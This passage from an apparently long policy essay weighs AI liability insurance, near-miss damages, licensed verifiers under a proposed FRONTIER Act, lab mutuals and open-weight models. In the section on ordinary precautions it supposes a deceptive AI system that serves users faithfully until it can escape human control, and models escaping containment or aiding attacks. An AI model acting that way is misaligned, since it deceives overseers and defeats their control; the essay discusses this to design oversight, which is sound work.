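If there were 1,000 near misses for every $16 trillion catastrophe, each near miss would cost the responsible company an extra $16 billion, less than the $20 billion Trout thinks one company can insure. If there were only ten, each would cost $1.6 trillion, which no lab could pay. Weil therefore says near-miss damages would work only if near misses were much more common than catastrophes.

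Nobody knows which figure is closer, because no such catastrophe has happened. A court would also have to decide whether an accident was a near miss, and *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* warns that reliable signs of a larger danger may be hard to find. A possible $16 billion penalty would give a lab a powerful reason to hide small accidents, including from its own insurer, and would make those accidents harder to insure. Trout and colleagues note that limiting punitive damages is one way to make liability more insurable, but Weil wants to expand them.

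*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* favors state premiums over near-miss damages if the state can price the risk accurately, because labs would know in advance what they had to fix and would spend less time in court. Accurate pricing would be difficult, because an agency would have to set the price before anything had gone wrong, whereas courts would at least have the facts of a real accident.

### Do ordinary precautions prevent the worst harms?

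Weil argues that insurers could reduce the risk of an uninsurable catastrophe without covering it. To avoid ordinary claims, a lab needs to protect its models from theft, contain them during tests and watch what its AI agents do. Those precautions should also make a catastrophe less likely. Trout is more cautious and expects efforts to prevent insurable catastrophes to reduce existential risk to the extent that the two have the same causes.

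Weil's main example is the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, because the worst scenarios would involve the same failures of safeguards and containment. If an insurer had required better containment to avoid paying for such an incident, it would also have made it harder for a more dangerous model to escape.

This is a good argument for expecting some overlap, but a single breach can't show how much. An insurer would also pay only for precautions that saved it money. Suppose basic monitoring costs $5 million a year and reduces expected claims by $8 million. The insurer would encourage it. A much better system costs another $40 million and reduces expected claims by only $1 million more, but it also cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which would be worth an average of $1 billion a year to the public. The insurer would still stop at basic monitoring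 because it wouldn't have to pay for most of the catastrophe.

The most expensive claims may also have little to do with the worst dangers. Anthropic's largest known settlement, for example, was over copyright. An insurer trying to reduce such claims would check where a lab got its books, which would not stop a model from escaping or helping someone attack a power grid. A policy that covered only catastrophes, as Trout recommends, would avoid this distraction, though the insurer would still care only about losses up to the policy's limit.

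The argument is weakest for dangers that cause no small accidents first. Weil gives the example of an AI system that understands its situation well enough to serve its users faithfully until it has a chance to escape human control. Such a system would cause no claims while it waited, so its insurer might even lower the premium over the years. A model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon might also cause no smaller losses first, since the first successful attack could be the catastrophe.

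Precautions against small accidents could still help in these cases. Strong containment, for example, might hold a deceptive model even if nobody knew it was deceptive. But the insurer would have no claims from which to learn that the containment needed to be stronger, and courts would have no near misses to punish. Weil accepts that if such warnings turn out to be unlikely, governments may have to approve AI systems in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with new medicines.

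## Who should choose, pay and discipline the inspector?

A government that wanted to approve AI systems in advance would need somebody to examine them. It could employ its own inspectors, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does. It could license private firms and make every lab hire one, or make labs buy insurance and leave the examining to insurers. These designs, and the voluntary insurance that labs can already buy, differ in who has a reason to find danger and who has the power to act on it:

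| Design | Who hires the inspector | Who loses money if the inspector misses a danger | Who can stop a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary insurance | The insurer | The insurer, up to the policy limit | Nobody, because the lab can go uninsured |
| Mandatory insurance | The insurer | The insurer, up to the policy limit | Insurers, if they all refuse cover and the state enforces the law |
| Licensed verifiers | Usually the lab | The verifier, if it loses its licence | The government, on the verifier's advice |
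| Government inspection | The government | Nobody directly | The government |

The US government has taken only a small step towards inspecting labs itself. Mollenkamp, a reporter for CQ-Roll Call, writes that President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Compulsory reviews could reach every lab in the country, but public inspectors can fail too. St Louis's inspectors visited the Loy-Lange factory four times without checking the tank that later exploded. A federal AI inspectorate would also have to recruit people whom the labs can probably pay far more.

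### Verifiers with a government licence

Legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote the 2023 paper *Regulatory Markets*. As Weil describes Hadfield's idea, AI developers would have to buy oversight from private regulators, which governments would license and hold to account. Policy analyst Dean Ball has argued for a similar arrangement called "private governance", which he likens to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation. The private inspectors in these proposals are independent verification organisations, or IVOs.

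The argument for verifiers is that legislators understand frontier AI less well than the labs do, and any detailed rule they write may soon be out of date. Legislators could instead set the result they want, such as a low enough risk of catastrophe, and let competing verifiers work out how to test for it. A writer from Fathom complains in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that the public now relies almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose.

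The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that neither chamber has passed, would require "very large" frontier developers to retain a verifier licensed by a new official in the Commerce Department. The requirement would cover only companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, over the past three years, have had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI.

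The verifier could interview staff and demand unredacted records. At least every six months, it would send a report to the lab and the government at the same time, so the lab could not soften the findings before officials saw them. The lab would have 14 days to explain what it would fix, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether that was enough. The public would get a redacted copy of the report. A lab that refused access could owe up to $1 million a day.

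A verifier that thought a catastrophe was imminent would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use, even inside the lab, and insurers have no comparable power. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the danger continued. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

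The FRONTIER Act is weaker on less urgent dangers. Its verification rules list fines for offences such as refusing access or misleading the government, but not for ignoring a verifier's recommendation. The government could still fine a lab that breaks its own published safety framework.

The bill also gives verifiers an odd standard, under which a lab's precautions are good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, so its expected harm is $10 billion. Read literally, the standard would let the model pass even if a $10 million safeguard could halve the risk. An insurer liable for enough of that harm would want the safeguard. But an insurer gains nothing from a model's benefits to the public, so it might refuse to cover a very useful model because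 of a modest risk.

### Where the legislation stands

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in committee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027.

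Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill as the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification. Parts of the industry disliked an earlier draft, which also relied on licensed verifiers. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about that draft's "aggressive auditing regime".

Several states have considered the same idea. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have protected developers from lawsuits if they met standards set by a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. It failed in the 2026 session. Virginia has told a state commission to study verifiers.

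Connecticut has gone furthest. Its governor signed a broad AI law, Senate Bill 5, on May 27, 2026, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. Weil reports that the law creates a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it. The April bill analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) gave January 31, 2029 as the deadline for an evaluation, so useful results may be years away.

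The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the federal bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on AI developers for auditing and verifying catastrophic risk, disclosing it or reporting incidents. Laws that apply to businesses generally would remain in force. A state that required frontier labs to buy insurance might face a legal dispute over whether the insurer's inspections counted as auditing.

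### Would verifiers compete to be lenient?

Weil objects to these schemes mainly because labs would usually choose and pay their own verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities could shop around for a credit-rating agency that would approve them, and the agencies felt pressure to be generous. Weil expects verifiers to behave the same way, because a strict one would lose clients to a more lenient one.

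A legal shield like the one in SB 813 would make this worse. Suppose a safeguard costs a lab $3 million a year and would reduce its expected lawsuit costs by $5 million, so the lab has a good reason to buy it. If a certificate already protects the lab from those lawsuits and doesn't require the safeguard, the lab would save nothing by buying it.

Supporters reply that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier that was too easy on labs. The FRONTIER Act would require revocation if a model the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the lab failed to carry out. This would give verifiers a good reason to put their warnings in writing.

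Weil answers that the government would need enough expertise to second-guess the verifiers and enough independence to resist the labs. If it had both, it would have much less need for private verifiers. This is a strong objection, but checking a verifier could still be easier than inspecting every lab. For example, the bill would let the government order another assessment to see whether it reached the same result. A bigger worry is that only two or three verifiers might be able to do the work. Revoking one licence could then leave a lab with nobody to inspect it, so officials might put up with a mediocre verifier.

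The threat of losing a licence may also be too small. In an invented example, an inspector finds a fault that adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster. If the inspector insists on an expensive repair, there is a 40% chance that the lab will take its business elsewhere. The verifier and the smaller insurer each earn $5 million a year in profit from the lab, and the larger insurer earns $20 million. The verifier's licence is worth $50 million in future profits.

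| Inspector | What it loses in a disaster | Average yearly cost of keeping quiet | Average yearly cost of insisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifier | Its $50 million licence | $500,000 | $2 million |
| Insurer with a $200 million limit | $200 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Insurer with a $2 billion limit | $2 billion | $20 million | $8 million |

The verifier would do better to keep quiet, and the smaller insurer would have no financial reason to prefer either choice. Only the larger insurer would clearly gain by insisting. Weil is therefore right that an insurer can have a better motive than a verifier, but whether it does depends on how much cover it has sold.

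In this example, insisting costs the inspector money only because the lab can switch to another one. The government could prevent that by assigning an inspector to each lab and paying the inspectors from a fee on all labs. Inspectors would then have less to gain from leniency, although they still wouldn't have to pay for a disaster.

The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from most lawsuits. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for deaths or serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Some protection may be necessary, because few firms would accept this work if one mistake could bankrupt them. Weil wants nearly the opposite rule, with insurers liable for false risk assessments as well as for claims on their policies.

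Weil thinks Congress could link verification to insurance with a single amendment to the bill, and that officials could then oversee the insurers without AI expertise. The second claim seems too optimistic. To set the minimum cover, officials would have to estimate how much harm a lab might do. To check that an insurer could pay, they would need some idea of how likely a large claim was and whether several labs might cause losses at once.

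### Who paid for the appliance and car tests?

Supporters of licensed verifiers often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private company whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Manufacturers pay UL to test their goods, so UL seems to have the same conflict of interest as a verifier paid by an AI lab, yet people trust it.

Weil thinks UL's history favours insurance instead. UL began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, supported by fire insurers who paid when buildings burned down and wanted honest advice about electricity. It earned its reputation while it answered to them. Manufacturers now pay UL, but this does less damage because the people who buy an appliance are usually the ones it might hurt, so they value a strict test. An AI model, by contrast, might attack a company that had never dealt with the lab.

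Weil prefers the example of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers founded in 1959. It rates cars partly on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians, who have no say in which car a driver buys. Nearly every US state requires car owners to carry liability insurance, so insurers pay when their customers injure someone. The institute's ratings help insurers judge that risk.

These are good examples of insurers paying for honest tests, but the insurers weren't judging their own customers. The fire insurers covered buildings and the car insurers cover drivers, so a carmaker infuriated by a bad rating would have no insurance at stake. Under Weil's proposal, an insurer that inspected a frontier lab would be judging its own customer, as the boiler insurer at Redcar did.

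An institute owned by the insurers of hospitals, banks and other companies that use AI would more closely resemble the car institute. These insurers could share the cost of testing frontier models and publish the results without worrying that a lab would cancel its policy. They would still need a law, or the labs' permission, to examine how a lab trained its models or used them internally. They would also have little reason to look for dangers that their customers' policies didn't cover.

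Insurers and verifiers could also work together. CSIS wants governments to license verifiers and speed up work on standards for them to apply, so that insurers have reliable information to price policies. The insurer would have money at risk, and the licence would make it harder to hire an incompetent inspector.

### A weak mandate and a strong one

Requiring labs to buy insurance might achieve very little if lawmakers wrote the requirement badly. Trout compares two versions:

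| | Weak mandate | Strong mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and companies that use AI | A few frontier labs |
| What it covers | Many kinds of harm, including small, frequent ones | Named catastrophes |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | Insurers must cover the named catastrophes |
| Captives | Allowed | Banned |
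| Insurer's financial strength | No minimum rating | A high rating |

Trout expects several insurers to compete to sell the weak version, because they would want a share of a new market and its claims data. They would exclude catastrophes from coverage if the law let them. If the law also accepted financially weak insurers, some of these might try to win customers by charging too little. The largest labs would use their own captive insurers instead.

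The weak mandate's one modest benefit is that it would probably speed up insurers' move from silent cover to separate AI policies, so businesses would have a clearer idea of what they had bought.

The strong mandate is more promising because an insurer with $2 billion at stake would have to study how a catastrophe might happen before selling the policy. This mandate differs from Weil's proposal, which would cover any harm private insurers can realistically pay for, including fairly ordinary accidents.

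Few insurers would willingly sell a policy this large, so Trout would let the labs form a mutual, as nuclear operators did with NEIL. If the labs failed to agree, the government would make insurance companies form a pool, called a joint underwriting association, to provide the cover.

The labs should prefer the mutual to a compulsory pool, which would charge more and probably do less to prevent losses. The mutual would return any surplus to the labs, and they would all benefit from the safety work it paid for. Either way, one insurer would end up covering every frontier lab, so a lab that disliked the insurer's conditions could not switch to a more lenient one.

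The premiums would be large but affordable. Trout expects smaller catastrophe policies to cost 6% to 10% of their limit, and at that rate $2 billion of cover would cost each lab $120 million to $200 million a year.

### Would rivals discipline one another?

Suppose five labs own a mutual equally, and one of them plans to skip some tests to release a model early. Skipping them adds one percentage point to the chance of a $2 billion claim, or $20 million to the mutual's average costs. The other four labs would each bear $4 million of that, so they have a reason to object.

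The lab in a hurry might expect to earn an extra $500 million from the early release, so it would go ahead even if the mutual charged it the full $20 million. To stop the release, the mutual would have to refuse cover, and the law would have to bar the lab from operating without cover.

That would give the other four labs the power to shut down a competitor. They might use it unfairly, or be too lenient because each expected to need the same favour later. They might also agree on rules that suited all five labs but left the public in danger. Power companies had less reason to behave like this because most did not compete for the same customers.

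A mutual could reduce these problems by hiring its own inspectors and telling its owners only the results. People from outside the industry could hold most of its board seats. Trout suggests that labs could lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear operators have done, although this could expose a lab's training methods to its rivals.

A mutual owned by labs would probably not qualify as a verifier under the FRONTIER Act either, because an applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry. Congress would have to change this rule or let the mutual hire a licensed verifier to do its inspections. A compulsory pool of outside insurers would meet the independence requirement more easily.

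### What if nobody will insure a lab?

Weil argues that if a lab has to slow down because it can't afford its premium, the system is working. This is reasonable when the premium is high because the lab is dangerous. But insurers might refuse to cover any lab because they have too little capital or don't understand the technology, and that refusal would be no evidence about which labs are safe.

If the law required insurance before anyone sold it, either labs would have to stop work or lawmakers would have to suspend the requirement. Trout does not want a lack of insurance to halt AI development and calls such a halt a "pyrrhic victory" for safety. Lawmakers would probably suspend the requirement before labs stopped work, because the labs have so much money and political influence.

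The FRONTIER Act avoids a similar problem by giving labs at least a year to hire a verifier after the government licenses the first one with room for a client. An insurance law could also take effect only once cover was available. But then it might never take effect, because labs that disliked the law could refuse to form a mutual and private insurers could refuse to sell policies. The compulsory pool would prevent these refusals from blocking the law.

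Governments create insurance pools like this one so that customers whom ordinary insurers reject can still get cover. If the pool had to accept every lab, it could charge a reckless lab a higher premium but could not stop it, and a lab with billions in revenue might simply pay. If the pool could turn a lab away, a group of insurance companies would decide whether one of the country's most important businesses could operate.

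A law could let the pool refuse cover but give the lab a quick appeal. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are a useful model. Under that Act, the Secretary would have to explain the danger and say what would end the order, and the lab could get a hearing and a decision within 30 days of asking. In a similar appeal, a government official would make the final decision, and the insurers' inspectors would supply much of the evidence. The government would still need some expertise of its own, which mandatory insurance was supposed to make less necessary.

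### Should public rules come first?

CSIS acknowledges that letting insurers set safety standards is somewhat uncomfortable, because nobody elects them and they don't have to consider the public interest beyond their own losses. But it argues that the alternative, a comprehensive federal law, has often been politically impossible or out of date by the time it passed.

Private inspection might also weaken the government's own ability to act. If insurers or verifiers seemed to have AI under control, lawmakers would have less reason to hire experts and build a capable agency. Then, if private inspection failed, the government would have few people who knew what to do. Trout takes this worry seriously and cites Anton Leicht's 2025 article *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* as an example. British boiler insurers actively lobbied against public inspection.

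In a more recent example, Schwarcz and Wolff argue that the United States could have required reports of serious cyberattacks twenty years earlier if regulators had not assumed that insurers and other private companies would collect the data. Everyone would then know more about which security measures work, and insurers would be better at their job. This is a good reason to require AI companies to report incidents now, whatever lawmakers later decide about insurance.

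CSIS favors insurance much more than Schwarcz and Wolff do, but it also gives priority to data. It wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to run an AI incident database modelled on the one that collects aviation safety reports. It calls this the cheapest of its four proposals and the one the others depend on.

Trout has several replies to the worry about crowding out. The threat of government action can keep private inspectors strict, and insurers and agencies can share data about accidents. Insurers can also try out a safety measure and then ask the government to require it of everyone, as they did with airbags. Fire codes developed in a similar way. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and state and local governments still adopt its model codes as law.

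Insurers might also lobby against the victims of AI accidents, since weaker liability laws would mean fewer claims. Trout points out that lawyers for injured people lobby too, and that courts in many places award more when a defendant has insurance. A study of the American laws that restricted lawsuits in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little evidence that insurers influenced them. This is fairly reassuring, but an insurer with only five customers would have an unusually strong reason to lobby for them.

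A government can build its own expertise even if private inspectors examine the labs. The FRONTIER Act would set up a federal office to read verifiers' reports, investigate incidents and review its rules every year. Its staff could gradually learn enough to question the verifiers. Officials would learn much less under an insurance law that only required them to check insurers' finances.

### Foreign labs and open-weight models

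All of these designs work best on a lab with offices, staff and money in the country that makes the rules. A foreign lab could refuse to admit inspectors and ignore a fine. The government's main leverage would be the power to deny the lab access to its market, much as oil ports can turn away a tanker without liability insurance.

Mandatory insurance has an advantage when a lab is foreign. If the lab had to buy cover from an approved insurer before selling its models in the United States, an American victim could recover money from the insurer even if the lab had no American assets. The insurer would want to inspect the lab before taking on that risk.

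Governments would have to decide which foreign insurers to approve. According to CSIS, China has announced measures to make AI insurance for businesses cheaper and easier to get, because it wants companies to adopt AI faster. A Chinese insurer might be well funded and still feel pressure to approve a Chinese lab. Trout's minimum financial rating would show whether an insurer could pay claims, but not whether it had inspected the lab properly.

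Market access gives a government much less leverage over a foreign lab that publishes its weights for free. A tanker has to come into port to unload its oil, but anyone can copy a file from a server abroad. The government could still require insurance from American companies that host the model or build products with it. Their insurers could test the published weights directly, which they usually can't do as fully with a closed model. The requirement would miss criminals who ran the model on their own computers, because they would not buy insurance.

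Some domestic labs could avoid verification too. A company with $4 billion of revenue over three years would fall below the FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold for verifiers, however dangerous its model was. If it had spent at least $1 billion on AI, it would need only a yearly audit of whether it followed its own safety framework. A lab that gave its models away might stay below the threshold for a long time.

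The bill's emergency orders would cover modified versions of a dangerous model and new models trained largely on its outputs. An order would bind the lab, its affiliates and anyone who knew about the order and worked with them to get around it. It would not necessarily bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights, and the government would struggle to find everyone who had.

An insurer could raise the premium for a lab that planned to publish a model's weights, or refuse to cover the release. Once the weights were public, the insurer could cancel the policy but could not recall the copies, so the inspector would have to find the danger before the release.
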